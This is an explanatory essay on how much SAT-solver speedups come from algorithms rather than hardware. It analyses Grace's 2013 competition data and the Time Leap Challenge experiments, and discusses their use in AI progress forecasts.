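# Software and hardware contributions to faster SAT solving

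## What SAT solvers do and how their progress is measured

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. A SAT solver is a program that decides this and, if the formula can be made true, supplies values that do so. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and programs for errors, and package managers use them to work out which pieces of software are compatible.

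Both SAT solvers and computers have become far faster since the 1990s, so running an old solver on a new machine would give part of the total gain. The *software gain* is the improvement from changing the solver on the same machine, and the *hardware gain* is the improvement from running the same solver on a different machine. Separating the two requires some knowledge of which operations take up a solver's running time.

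### Formulas and the worst case

Solvers read formulas in a standard form. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a group of literals joined by "or", and a formula is a group of clauses joined by "and". Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give a small example with three variables and four clauses:

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3) and (not x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3)

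Every clause needs at least one true literal. If x1 is true, the third clause forces x2 to be true, and with both true, the second clause forces x3 to be false. All four clauses now hold, so the formula is satisfiable. Trying all eight combinations of values would also have worked, but n variables have 2^n combinations, and 300 variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

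In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete, so a computer can efficiently rewrite any problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a timetable or a route, as a SAT formula. A method that solved every SAT formula in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length) would solve all those problems quickly, and P would equal NP. According to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026), most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, even when clauses have only three literals. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Aaronson mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026).

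Worst-case results concern the hardest formulas of each size, which may not resemble the formulas people want to solve. Vardi (2014) described how theorists had proved that the solvers of the day must take exponential time on certain families of formulas, while practitioners, undeterred, went on solving industrial instances with millions of variables. (An instance is one particular formula given to a solver.) The usual explanation is that industrial instances have a hidden structure that solvers exploit, though nobody has a full account of how. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. *The International SAT Solver Competitions*, by Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues, reports that in the 2011 competition the smallest purpose-built hard instance that no solver finished had 141 variables, while the largest application instance that at least one solver finished had 10 million.

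### From backtracking to clause learning

Until the late 1990s, solvers that could also prove a formula unsatisfiable relied mostly on DPLL, a search method from 1962 with the initials of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It repeats three steps:

1. Decide: pick a variable that has no value yet and give it one.
2. Propagate: wherever all the literals of a clause but one are false, make the last one true. Repeat until nothing more follows.
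3. Backtrack: if every literal of some clause is false, there is a conflict. Return to the most recent decision whose other value is still untried, undo everything since, and switch it.

The search ends with "satisfiable" when every variable has a value and no clause is in conflict. It ends with "unsatisfiable" when a conflict occurs and no decision is left to switch. In the example above, the solver needed only one decision, x1, and propagation set the other variables.

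DPLL keeps no record of why a branch failed. Suppose a formula includes the clauses (not a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c). The solver first sets d, a variable in none of these clauses, to true, and then sets a to true. The first two clauses force b and c to be true, which violates the third, so DPLL switches a to false. If other clauses make that branch fail too, DPLL backtracks further and switches d to false. It may then set a to true again and run into the same conflict. If DPLL makes k unrelated decisions before a, it can run into this conflict as many as 2^k times.

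Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the method that replaced DPLL, first finds the cause of the conflict. The third clause failed because b and c were both true. Combining it with the first clause, which makes b true whenever a is true, gives (not a or not c). Combining that with the second clause gives (not a), which the solver adds to the formula as a learned clause. The learned clause does not contain d, so the solver can jump back over d and set a to false permanently.

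The combining step is a standard rule of logic called resolution, which allows an exact comparison of the two methods. A DPLL run on an unsatisfiable formula corresponds to a resolution proof that must derive an intermediate clause again each time it needs one. A CDCL run corresponds to a proof that can reuse intermediate clauses, and Fichte and colleagues note that such proofs can be exponentially shorter. A processor that executes ten times as many instructions per second cuts running times by a factor of about ten, while a better method can save a factor that grows with the formula. The measured gain from software therefore depends on the instances used.

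The solver GRASP introduced the CDCL scheme in 1996. Chaff made it much faster, largely by taking account of how real machines handle memory. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues observed in *Chaff* (2001) that solvers usually spent more than 90 per cent of their running time on propagation. The main bottleneck was memory access, made worse because the required data was often missing from the cache, the small, fast store next to the processor. Their remedy was watched literals. The solver watches two literals per clause that are not false, and checks the clause again only when one of them becomes false. It then does not need to update the clauses when it backtracks.

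Chaff also chose its decisions by activity, keeping a counter for each literal that went up whenever a new clause contained it. Chaff reduced all the counters at intervals and picked the unassigned literal with the highest count, which favoured literals from recent conflicts. Finally, it restarted often, clearing all assignments but keeping the learned clauses that were still relevant, so that it could revise bad early decisions.

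Moskewicz and colleagues found Chaff one to two orders of magnitude faster than GRASP and another solver, SATO, on difficult instances from chip design. Chaff solved all 100 instances in one set from microprocessor verification in a total of 457 seconds. SATO failed on 32 of the first 41, and the experimenters then stopped testing it on that set. All the solvers ran on the same 336 MHz machine, so the speedup is by definition entirely a software gain. However, Chaff's designers fitted it to the hardware, and the gain might have been larger or smaller on a machine with a different balance between processor and memory.

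### Competitions, instance counts and running times

Much of the evidence on solver speed comes from competitions, including the results that Katja Grace analysed in 2013. The first three were held in Paderborn in 1992, as part of the DIMACS challenge in 1993, and in Beijing in 1996. The DIMACS challenge introduced the file format that solvers still read. The regular series began in 2002 and by 2023 had comprised 15 SAT Competitions, five SAT Races and one SAT Challenge (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023, *The Results of SAT Competition 2023*). Anyone may enter a solver. The organisers run all the entries in a track on the same instances, and an instance counts as unsolved if the solver exceeds the time limit.

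This works well for ranking one year's solvers but not for comparing different years, because the instances and the machines change along with the solvers. The organisers also keep the test hard on purpose. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes how they chose 300 new instances and 100 from earlier years, after discarding every new submission that MiniSat, a widely used solver from the 2000s, could solve in under ten minutes. The winner solved 264 of the 400. Comparing that score with one from 2005 would not measure progress. To do that, researchers need a benchmark set, a fixed collection of instances on which they can compare old and new solvers.

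Given such a set, one common measure is the running time on instances that the solvers of both years solved, which yields a simple ratio such as "eight times faster". But a comparison of SATO with Chaff on this measure would leave out the 32 instances that SATO failed to solve, where Chaff's advantage was probably greatest.

The other common measure is the number of instances solved within the time limit. It counts instances that the older solver could not finish, but it cannot exceed the number of instances in the set. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), a modern solver on a modern machine solved 225 of the 241 instances from the 1993 DIMACS challenge, nearly all in less than a second. Even a solver a thousand times faster could have solved at most 16 more. Many very recent instances, on the other hand, are too large to run on an old machine at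 all. A fair set has to fall between these extremes, and the people who compile it have some freedom in choosing where.

The number of instances solved also depends on the time limit. In the 2020 competition, the eventual runner-up had solved more instances than the winner after 2,000 seconds but lost its lead by the 5,000-second limit. To give speed some weight, the organisers ranked solvers by PAR-2. This score adds up a solver's running time in seconds for each solved instance and twice the time limit, here 10,000, for each unsolved one, and the solver with the lowest total wins.

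Solvers also have different strengths, which complicates measurement. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical solver that takes, for each instance, the best result of any solver in a group. In 2020 it solved 316 of the 400 instances, 52 more than the winner. Nobody can run it, since that would require knowing in advance which real solver to pick. It is a useful upper bound on what a group can do, but it rewards variety, so three mediocre solvers that succeed on different instances can score higher than three good ones that succeed on the same instances.

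### Separating software from hardware

The simplest way to isolate the software gain is to run different solvers on the same machine. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) did this with winning solvers from 1992 to 2022 on hardware from 2016. This method does not measure the hardware gain, and it can make recent solvers look better than they are, because developers test their ideas on instances from past competitions. For example, the developers of the 2022 winner, which builds on the 2021 winner, could test it on the 2021 instances. Biere and colleagues therefore used instances from six competition years between 2002 and 2022, reasoning that developers were unlikely to have tuned recent solvers for the oldest ones.

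The alternative is to run an old and a new solver on an old and a new machine, which fills a table with four cells. These running times are invented:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solver | 1,000 seconds | 50 seconds |
| New solver | 100 seconds | 2 seconds |

Reading down the columns gives the software gain, which is 10 on the old machine and 25 on the new one. Reading across the rows gives the hardware gain, which is 20 with the old solver and 50 with the new one. The total speedup of 500 can be split as 10 × 50 or 20 × 25, depending on whether the solver or the machine changes first, and neither order is more correct. Multiplying the two gains measured from the old starting point, 10 and 20, gives only 200. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the new solver and the new machine working well together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

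Fichte and colleagues raced new solvers on an old machine (Team SW) against old solvers on a new machine (Team HW), which are opposite corners of the table. In the invented example, Team HW would win, with 50 seconds against 100. The race shows which single change helps more, but it leaves out new solvers on a new machine, so assessing the combined effect requires the whole table. If the table holds numbers of solved instances instead of times, gains are measured as differences, and the ceiling on solved instances can shrink the gain in the bottom right-hand corner.

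"Machine" also needs a definition, because a newer computer may have a higher clock speed, larger caches, more memory and more processor cores, and an experiment can include some of these improvements and limit others. Fichte and colleagues chose a server processor over a newer desktop chip partly for its larger caches, which usually help SAT solvers. But they limited each run to 512 megabytes of memory, because Intel machines from around 2002 rarely had more, and they used only solvers that run on a single core, because old hardware offered little parallelism. The hardware gain they measured therefore excludes most of the growth in memory and all of the growth in the number of cores.

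Omitting cores may matter less for SAT than one would expect. The best parallel solver of the 2020 competition solved 283 of the 400 instances, using 32 threads on a machine with 64 virtual cores. The best single-core solver solved 264, though on a different machine. The parallel solver's 64-thread version solved only 271, and Froleyks and colleagues point out that threads compete for memory. Spreading the work over many computers did better, with 299 instances solved in 1,000 seconds.

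Compilers, which translate a solver's source code into machine instructions, are hard to classify because they are software but not part of the solver. Both experiments used modern compilers for the old solvers wherever the source code had survived, so any improvement in compilers since the 1990s also benefits those solvers and is not counted as software gain.

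## Katja Grace's 2013 analysis of competition results

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves its own software and the improved version makes further improvements. The speed of this process would depend partly on how fast software can improve, and MIRI wanted historical evidence of that rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) presents data on SAT solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning.

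MIRI's announcement of the report, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* (2013), defines algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. This definition isolates the software gain, but only part of Grace's SAT data fits it because the competition organisers changed their machines between 2009 and 2011.

### The competition data

Grace used results from the SAT Competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which produced 190,074 timings on 3,015 instances. The instances were industrial, handcrafted or random, and most appeared in only one year. Of the 1,294 industrial and handcrafted instances, 279 appeared more than once, and Grace could compare 189 across consecutive competitions because at least one solver had finished them both times.

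For each of these instances, Grace took the fastest time of any entrant in each year and divided the later time by the earlier one. An instance that took 100 seconds in 2007 and 60 seconds in 2009 has a ratio of 0.6. The mean of all the ratios gives the change over two years, and its square root gives the change per year. The running times ranged over about six orders of magnitude, so the few slowest instances would have determined the result of a simpler comparison of total times.

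Grace treated random instances differently because the organisers generate new ones for every competition. They reuse the methods for generating them, so she compared 25 types of random instance that solvers had finished in more than one competition. About half the instances of each type are satisfiable, and solving times differ greatly between satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances. The median time falls near the boundary between the two groups and can shift from one to the other by chance, so Grace used the 25th and 75th percentiles of the best times.

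The table gives the mean ratio of later to earlier time, with the annual reduction in brackets.

| Instances | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 0.75 (13%) | 0.41 (36%) | 0.65 (19%) |
| Random, 25th percentile | 0.89 (6%) | 0.47 (31%) | 0.78 (12%) |
| Random, 75th percentile | 0.59 (23%) | 0.30 (45%) | 0.51 (29%) |

The ratios varied widely around these means. Those for industrial and handcrafted instances were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so some instances took nearly as long as before and others took a tiny fraction of the time. A few took between two and ten times longer.

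Harder instances improved more. Among the industrial and handcrafted instances, times fell by 9% a year where the best earlier time was under a second, by 14% where it was between one and 100 seconds, and by 24% where it was over 100 seconds. Chance may explain part of this pattern. An instance that a solver finishes quickly by luck is more likely to be classed as easy, and will probably take longer the next time. Something like this may have happened with the random instances. At the 25th percentile, the types that had taken less than a second took 57% longer two years later, and solvers are unlikely to have become that much worse.

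Grace estimates SAT progress at 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem, in the report's summary and at around 10% in its conclusion. Neither figure matches her tables, where the rates for the two periods combined are 12%, 19% and 29%, and she does not explain the discrepancy. MIRI repeated the 5–15% range in its announcement.

### Problems with the measurement

The organisers used the same 3.00 GHz Intel Xeon processors in 2007 and 2009. In 2011 they switched to a newer model with a slower clock (2.67 GHz) but four times the cache and 16 times the memory, so only the first period's figures, such as the 13% for industrial and handcrafted instances, are pure software gains. Grace thought, probably rightly, that the new hardware was unlikely to explain the whole acceleration after 2009. For the industrial and handcrafted instances, the new machines would have had to run solvers about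 1.8 times as fast to turn a ratio of 0.75 into 0.41. A bigger worry is that the second period has only 51 comparisons, most of them on hard instances, while the first has 138.

The analysis leaves out instances that solvers finished in only one of the two years, since they have no ratio. This hides the largest gains, as in the comparison of SATO with Chaff. It also hides the largest losses, though there were presumably fewer of those. Because the analysis takes the fastest entrant on each instance, it compares the virtual best solvers of the two years, which favours the year with more, or more varied, entrants.

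Developers could also have tuned their solvers to the recurring instances, which the organisers publish. Grace doubted that this mattered much, because progress was greater on the random instances, which did not exist yet when developers were tuning their solvers. But the table shows greater progress on random instances only at the 75th percentile. At the 25th, progress was 12% a year on random instances and 19% on the others.

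The choice of average has a large effect. If one instance goes from 100 seconds to 10 and another from 100 seconds to 120, the ratios of new time to old are 0.1 and 1.2. Their arithmetic mean is 0.65, the same as Grace's overall figure, which suggests that solvers are about 1.5 times faster. Their geometric mean, the square root of 0.1 × 1.2, is 0.35, which suggests that they are about 2.9 times faster. The arithmetic mean is right for working out how long a batch of instances takes now if they all used to take equally long. The geometric mean is better for the typical factor by which times have shrunk, because it treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite.

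Random variation in running times further inflates the arithmetic mean. If solvers have made no progress on two instances, one might by luck take 5 seconds in the first year and 20 in the second, while the other takes 20 and then 5. The ratios are 4 and 0.25, and their arithmetic mean is about 2.1, as if solvers had become half as fast. Their geometric mean is 1, which correctly indicates no change. Grace recognised that the method gives too much weight to instances that solvers happened to finish quickly in the first year, so it systematically understates progress.

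Grace did not publish a geometric mean, but her description of the ratios allows a rough guess. If nine in ten ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest were all 2, the arithmetic mean would be 0.65, as in the real data, and the geometric mean would be about 0.44. On these invented numbers, solvers would have become 2.3 times faster in two years, rather than the 1.5 times implied by the arithmetic mean.

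### Marques-Silva's timings

The report also reproduces two sets of timings from João Marques-Silva, one of the designers of GRASP, who later expressed doubts about how much solvers were still improving. They suggest much faster progress. In the first set, the best time on an instance called bf1355-638 fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a factor of about 16,000. The second set compares five solvers on nine instances, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Five of the nine are shown here, with times in seconds:

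| Instance | Posit (1994) | GRASP (1996) | Chaff (2003) | MiniSat (2003) | PicoSAT (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 310.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 34.55 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 17.47 | 110.97 | 44.95 |
| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 99.1 | 71.89 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

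Marques-Silva chose the instances in the first set to illustrate how fast solvers had improved, so they are weak evidence about the average instance. For this reason, Grace trusted competitions more than retrospective collections. She could not establish what hardware was used for either set. If each solver ran on a machine from its own time, the figures combine software and hardware gains.

Hardware cannot account for a speedup of thousands of times in two years. The jump between Posit and GRASP coincides with the change from DPLL to clause learning, and Chaff brought another large gain on several instances. Solving times changed little after that. PicoSAT was slower than MiniSat, which is five years older, on two of the instances in the table and faster on two. Grace's competition data begin in 2007, after the largest gains, so a rate of 13% or 19% a year may be accurate for the years they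 cover but far too low for the 1990s.

### Comparing the software gain with hardware

The report's best-known finding is that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. This is a judgement across all the domains, based mostly on evidence from domains other than SAT. In chess, Go and physics simulations, Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of all progress. The SAT chapter does not measure hardware gains, because the competition data did not include the same solver run on both an old and a new machine.

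For illustration, suppose that machines double in speed every two years. Because speedups multiply, we compare their logarithms. A ratio of 0.75 over two years (13% a year) is a speedup of 1.33, and log 1.33 / log 2 is about 0.4, so software would have improved at about 40% of the hardware rate. A ratio of 0.65 (19% a year) gives about 60%.

Other choices of figure give very different answers, so Grace's SAT data are compatible with either hardware or software having contributed more. The 5–15% a year in the report's summary would be 15–47% of the hardware rate, below the 50–100% range. The guess of 0.44 for the geometric mean would be about 120% of the hardware rate, which would put software ahead.

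Grace suggested that a better approach would be to run historical algorithms on modern hardware. The Time Leap Challenge later did this and also ran modern solvers on an old machine.

### Use in AI forecasting

AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a page from a research project on AI forecasting, repeats the 50–100% range "with low confidence". Grace's report was also used in a more influential forecast, which Scott Alexander describes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, and when developers would have that much. Cotra had to assume a rate of algorithmic progress because better algorithms reduce the amount needed. One of her inputs was the AI researcher Paul Christiano's reading of Grace's six domains, according to which the computation needed for a fixed task halved every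 13 to 36 months.

SAT solvers improved more slowly than that. A reduction of 19% a year halves the running time in about 39 months, and a reduction of 13% a year halves it in five years. Machine learning progressed much faster. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Alexander judged that Cotra's forecast came out about twenty years too late, and some later commentators blame the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed.

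Robin Hanson, an economist who had seen a draft of Grace's report, was interested in why the two rates should be similar at all. Huge companies develop hardware in a coordinated way, he wrote in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), while many small groups develop algorithms and copy each other. He considered four explanations:

- Digital technologies may simply improve faster than others.
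- Both fields may depend on better software tools.
- Better algorithms may drive hardware progress.
- Better hardware may drive algorithmic progress, because it lets researchers try out more ideas.

Hanson found the last of these the most plausible. He later added a variant, in which researchers already know algorithms that work better, but only on larger machines. In either case, some of the software gain would depend on hardware improvements, even though all of it would appear as software progress in an experiment on a single machine. Hanson concluded that an AI system improving only its own algorithms would be less likely to achieve huge gains.

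The history of SAT solvers gives this theory mixed support. Chaff's designers built it around the cache of contemporary processors, which suggests that hardware shapes algorithms. But the improvement from Posit to GRASP was far too large and sudden to result from gradual progress in hardware, unless machines had just crossed a threshold that made clause learning practical. A third factor, such as the speed at which researchers learn from one another, could also drive both rates, but that would leave unexplained why other technologies that depend on the same factor have not improved as fast.

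Some critics doubted that Grace's domains could reveal much about AI. In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), one commenter asked why these were natural domains to study, and another replied that Grace had probably chosen them because data were easy to find. SAT solving is also a mature field in which specialists refine solutions to a precisely defined problem, whereas progress towards general AI may depend on finding new ways to frame the problem. A participant in the same discussion defended including SAT because its gains benefit other fields, noting that researchers in AI planning had once obtained tenfold speedups just by translating their problems into SAT.

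More recent work asks how much progress a given amount of research buys. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation from the economics of growth:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. The exponent β determines how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves, and λ determines how much extra effort helps at any one time. If A and I both grow at steady rates, the left-hand side is constant, so the fall in A^(−β) must offset the rise in I^λ. Therefore r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort", equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I.

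Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, considers what happens when AI systems do all the research on their own software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. If r is above 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one and progress accelerates without limit, whereas progress slows down if r is below 1. This assumes that research needs only thinking. Acceleration is less likely if research also needs computation-heavy experiments.

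Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of people publishing on SAT solvers and assumed that the solvers' efficiency doubled every two years from 1997 to 2018. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives r = 4.17. A statistical model that allows for random variation gives a median of 3.54, with a 90% interval from 1.28 to 6.90. Of the four software fields for which they had only one data point, SAT solving has the highest median and is the only one whose interval lies entirely above 1.

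However, Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time rather than measuring it. They combined the Time Leap Challenge's conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law. The estimate therefore assumes a split between software and hardware, so it cannot be evidence for one. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess engine Stockfish, which has far more detailed records and an estimated r of 0.83.

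Grace's rates illustrate how much r depends on the assumption. The simple estimate of 4.17 implies that the number of SAT researchers grew by about 8% a year. If that growth rate also held from 2007 to 2011, Grace's 19% a year would give an r of about 2.5, and her 13% would give about 1.7. The 5–15% in her summary would give an r from 0.6 to 2, a range that includes the threshold.

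## The Time Leap Challenge: old and new solvers on old and new machines

Grace had no results for the same solver on an old and a new machine. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider obtained some using a working computer from 1999 and a collection of solvers from the early 2000s. They took the idea from Sebastian Stiller, who had proposed a similar comparison as a thought experiment about integer programming, a related optimisation problem.

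The Time Leap Challenge was published in 2020 and later revised. The revision replaced two of the three old solvers, and software's modest lead over hardware shrank to almost nothing.

### The set-up

The old machine had 1.5 GB of memory and a Pentium III processor running at 467 MHz. Fichte and colleagues had collected even older computers, but modern operating systems and solvers need about 1 GB of memory, and the Pentium II could use only half of that. The new machine, bought in 2019, had 128 GB of memory and two Intel Xeon processors with a base frequency of 2.6 GHz. Each run used one core and was limited to 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory.

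Both machines ran modern versions of Linux with modern compilers, because the old Linux distributions are no longer available in full and lack drivers for new chips. The old solvers were also hard to find. Siege, a strong solver from 2003, survives only as an executable, since its author had retired and the source code seems to be lost. Other old solvers often crashed or solved fewer instances when compiled for 64-bit systems, so the experimenters compiled 32-bit versions.

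The 200 instances came from an existing benchmark set, which other researchers had sampled by difficulty from the competitions of 2009 and 2012. In a trial on another modern machine, the solver Glucose solved 189 of them in an average of 86 seconds, while old solvers could still solve many. Using this set probably helped the new solvers somewhat, because developers had widely used it for tuning.

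### The 2020 results and the wrong answers

In the 2020 version, Team SW (new solvers on the old machine) solved 106 instances with Glucose, 98 with CaDiCaL and 77 with MapleSat19. Team HW (old solvers on the new machine) solved 93 with siege, 76 with GRASP and 71 with zChaff, a version of Chaff. Team SW's best, average and worst scores were all higher than Team HW's, and it won eight of the nine pairings between individual solvers. Each team's virtual best solver solved 124 instances. Fichte and colleagues concluded that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware.

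The Time Leap Challenge did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct, so it counted wrong answers as solved instances. Biere and colleagues later called the experiment "bogus", partly because it used few solvers and a small, uncommon set of instances, but mainly because of the wrong answers. The instance AProVE07-04, for example, is unsatisfiable, but zChaff answered "satisfiable" within 0.1 seconds without making a single decision, and GRASP gave the same answer.

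Excluding instances that only zChaff had solved, Biere and colleagues found nine conflicting answers for Team HW and seven for Team SW. They said that correcting the errors would make Team SW look much better, but gave no corrected totals.

GRASP's results look suspicious. It solved almost as many instances on the old machine (73) as on the new one (76), as one would expect if many of its answers were instant and wrong. Siege, a much later solver, solved only 37 on the old machine. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, ran a patched version of GRASP on 300 competition instances from 2011, and it solved 35, compared with 117 for siege.

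### The revision

Fichte and colleagues dated their revision February 2021, but it did not appear on the preprint server until July 2023. This time they checked the solvers' answers, though the check is limited because old solvers cannot produce a proof when they declare a formula unsatisfiable.

zChaff had given nine wrong answers, and GRASP had a bug in the code that reads the formula. The revision dropped both and added Forklift and Jerusat, two other solvers from 2003. It also held the new machine to its base frequency of 2.6 GHz, where the 2020 version had used 3.0 GHz, because a processor at maximum speed may slow itself down when it gets hot.

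The table gives the number of instances solved in the revision, out of 200.

| Solver | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |
| Virtual best of the new solvers | 124 | 198 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| siege, version 3 (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| Virtual best of the old solvers | 53 | 134 |

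Biere and colleagues had expected the correction to widen Team SW's lead. It did not, because Forklift was much stronger than the solvers that had to be removed. Fichte and colleagues still write that Team SW "clearly wins" in comparisons of the best, average or worst solvers, a sentence carried over from the 2020 version, where it was true. In the revision, the best solvers tie at 105, the averages are 92.3 and 90.7, and the worst solvers differ by one instance. Team HW's virtual best solver wins by 134 to 124. Fichte and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they find "no clear winner" and a slight advantage for Team SW.

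A lead of one or two instances means very little, because it could easily disappear if someone repeated the experiment. Four solvers ran on the same old machine with the same limits in both versions, but their counts changed. Glucose went from 106 to 105, CaDiCaL from 98 to 100, MapleSat19 from 77 to 72 and siege from 37 to 43.

The choice of team members matters even more. A later version of siege, from 2004, solved 116 instances on the new machine. If Fichte and colleagues had chosen it instead of the 2003 version, Team HW would have had the best solver in the race by 11 instances. In the 2020 version, however, it had solved only 93 despite a faster clock, so its score may not be reliable either. MiniSat from 2008 solved 173 on the new machine, but they considered it too recent for a team of old solvers.

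### Splitting the gain between software and hardware

The revision has results for all four combinations of solver and machine. Adding up the three solvers in each group gives these totals, out of a possible 600:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 124 | 272 |
| New solvers | 277 | 559 |

These calculations are not in the paper. Changing only the machine multiplies the total by 272/124 = 2.19, changing only the solvers by 277/124 = 2.23, and changing both by 559/124 = 4.51.

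As in the invented example in the first section, the split depends on which change comes first. If the solvers change first, software contributes a factor of 2.23. If the machine changes first, software contributes 559/272 = 2.06. A reasonable compromise is to average the two orders, using logarithms because the factors multiply:

software share = ½ × (log 2.23 + log 2.06) / log 4.51 ≈ 51%

That leaves 49% for hardware. In the 2020 version, the old solvers totaled 158 on the old machine and 240 on the new one, while the new solvers totaled 281 on the old machine and 573 on the new one. These totals give 56% for software and 44% for hardware, but they include the wrong answers.

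Other ways of using the revision's results give similar splits. Software's share is 47% with the virtual best solvers and exactly 50% with the best single solver in each cell (43, 105, 105 and 188). Replacing the 2003 version of siege with the 2004 version changes the 51% to 48%. Software and hardware therefore contributed about equally on these instances, and the data cannot show which contributed slightly more.

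### Why counts are not speedups

The factor of 4.51 compares the number of instances solved, not the speed of solving. Suppose a solver can finish 40 instances within 900 seconds and would need between 900 and 9,000 seconds for another 30. Making it ten times faster raises the count from 40 to 70, a factor of 1.75. If only ten instances fell in that range, the factor would be 1.25. The number of instances in that range depends on the benchmark set as much as on the solver.

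*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites much larger speedups for integer programming, of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s from algorithms and hardware combined. The figures for integer programming and SAT solving measure different things, so they don't show that integer programming improved more.

A time limit also hides how much longer a solver would have needed. An instance that would take an old solver 901 seconds and one that would take it a year both count as unsolved. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar effect in tests of integer programming software, where older versions reached the time limit more often, so the tests understated how slow they were.

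No solver can finish more than 200 instances. On the new machine, the new solvers each left between 12 and 16 unsolved, and their virtual best solver left two. This ceiling reduces the gain from whichever improvement is added second. Software multiplies the total solved by 2.23 on the old machine but only 2.06 on the new one, and hardware multiplies it by 2.19 with the old solvers but only 2.02 with the new ones. Because both gains shrink by about the same proportion, the ceiling has little effect on the 51:49 split. It has a larger effect on the combined gain, which would probably have been well above 4.51 if more hard instances had been available.

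For the same reason, the totals cannot show whether new solvers and new machines work especially well together. Multiplying the separate gains gives 2.19 × 2.23 = 4.90, more than the actual 4.51, which suggests that each reduces the other's benefit. Adding the gains suggests the opposite. The new machine alone adds 148 solved instances and the new solvers alone add 153, which makes 301, but together they add 435.

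New solvers on the old machine finished about as many instances in 900 seconds as old solvers on the new machine. This suggests that changing the solver gave roughly the same speedup as changing the machine, at least for instances near the limit of what either pairing could solve in that time. The new machine's clock was 5.6 times as fast, and its processor also did more work per cycle. If it did five times as much, a figure chosen only for illustration, the hardware and software speedups would each be about 28, which over twenty years is a doubling roughly every four years.

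This affects the estimate by Erdil and colleagues, which assumed that hardware speed doubled every two years, or grew by a factor of about 1,000 over twenty years. For one core of the new machine to be 1,000 times as fast as the old one, it would have to do about 180 times as much work per cycle, which is implausible. With a four-year doubling, their simple estimate of the returns to research effort would fall from 4.17 to about 2.

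### What the split depends on

All the old solvers in the revision date from 2003, when CDCL had already replaced DPLL, so the comparison leaves out that change, which was probably the largest software gain. To get some idea of its size, Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in the styles of several periods. He wrote them all in the same plain manner, without special hardware tricks, so the differences between them come mostly from the algorithms.

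| Knuth's program | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 6 | 6 |
| DPLL with look-ahead | 16 | 19 |
| CDCL | 30 | 98 |
| CDCL with preprocessing | 36 | 111 |

The DPLL program solved no more instances on hardware twenty years newer, and satz, a solver from 1998, solved 9 instead of 7. Both ran faster on the new machine, but in the worst case each additional decision doubles the size of a DPLL search, so a machine 28 times as fast can search only about five decisions deeper in the same time. Few instances were close enough to the time limit for that to help.

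Applying the same calculation to Knuth's plain DPLL and CDCL programs attributes 79% of the gain to software and 21% to hardware. The exact figures are not robust, because they start from only six solved instances, but software clearly accounts for more of the gain the further back the comparison starts.

Answer checking probably matters here too. In the 2020 version, Knuth's DPLL program with a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search, solved 45 instances on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues called this result remarkable. In the revision, the same combination solved 12.

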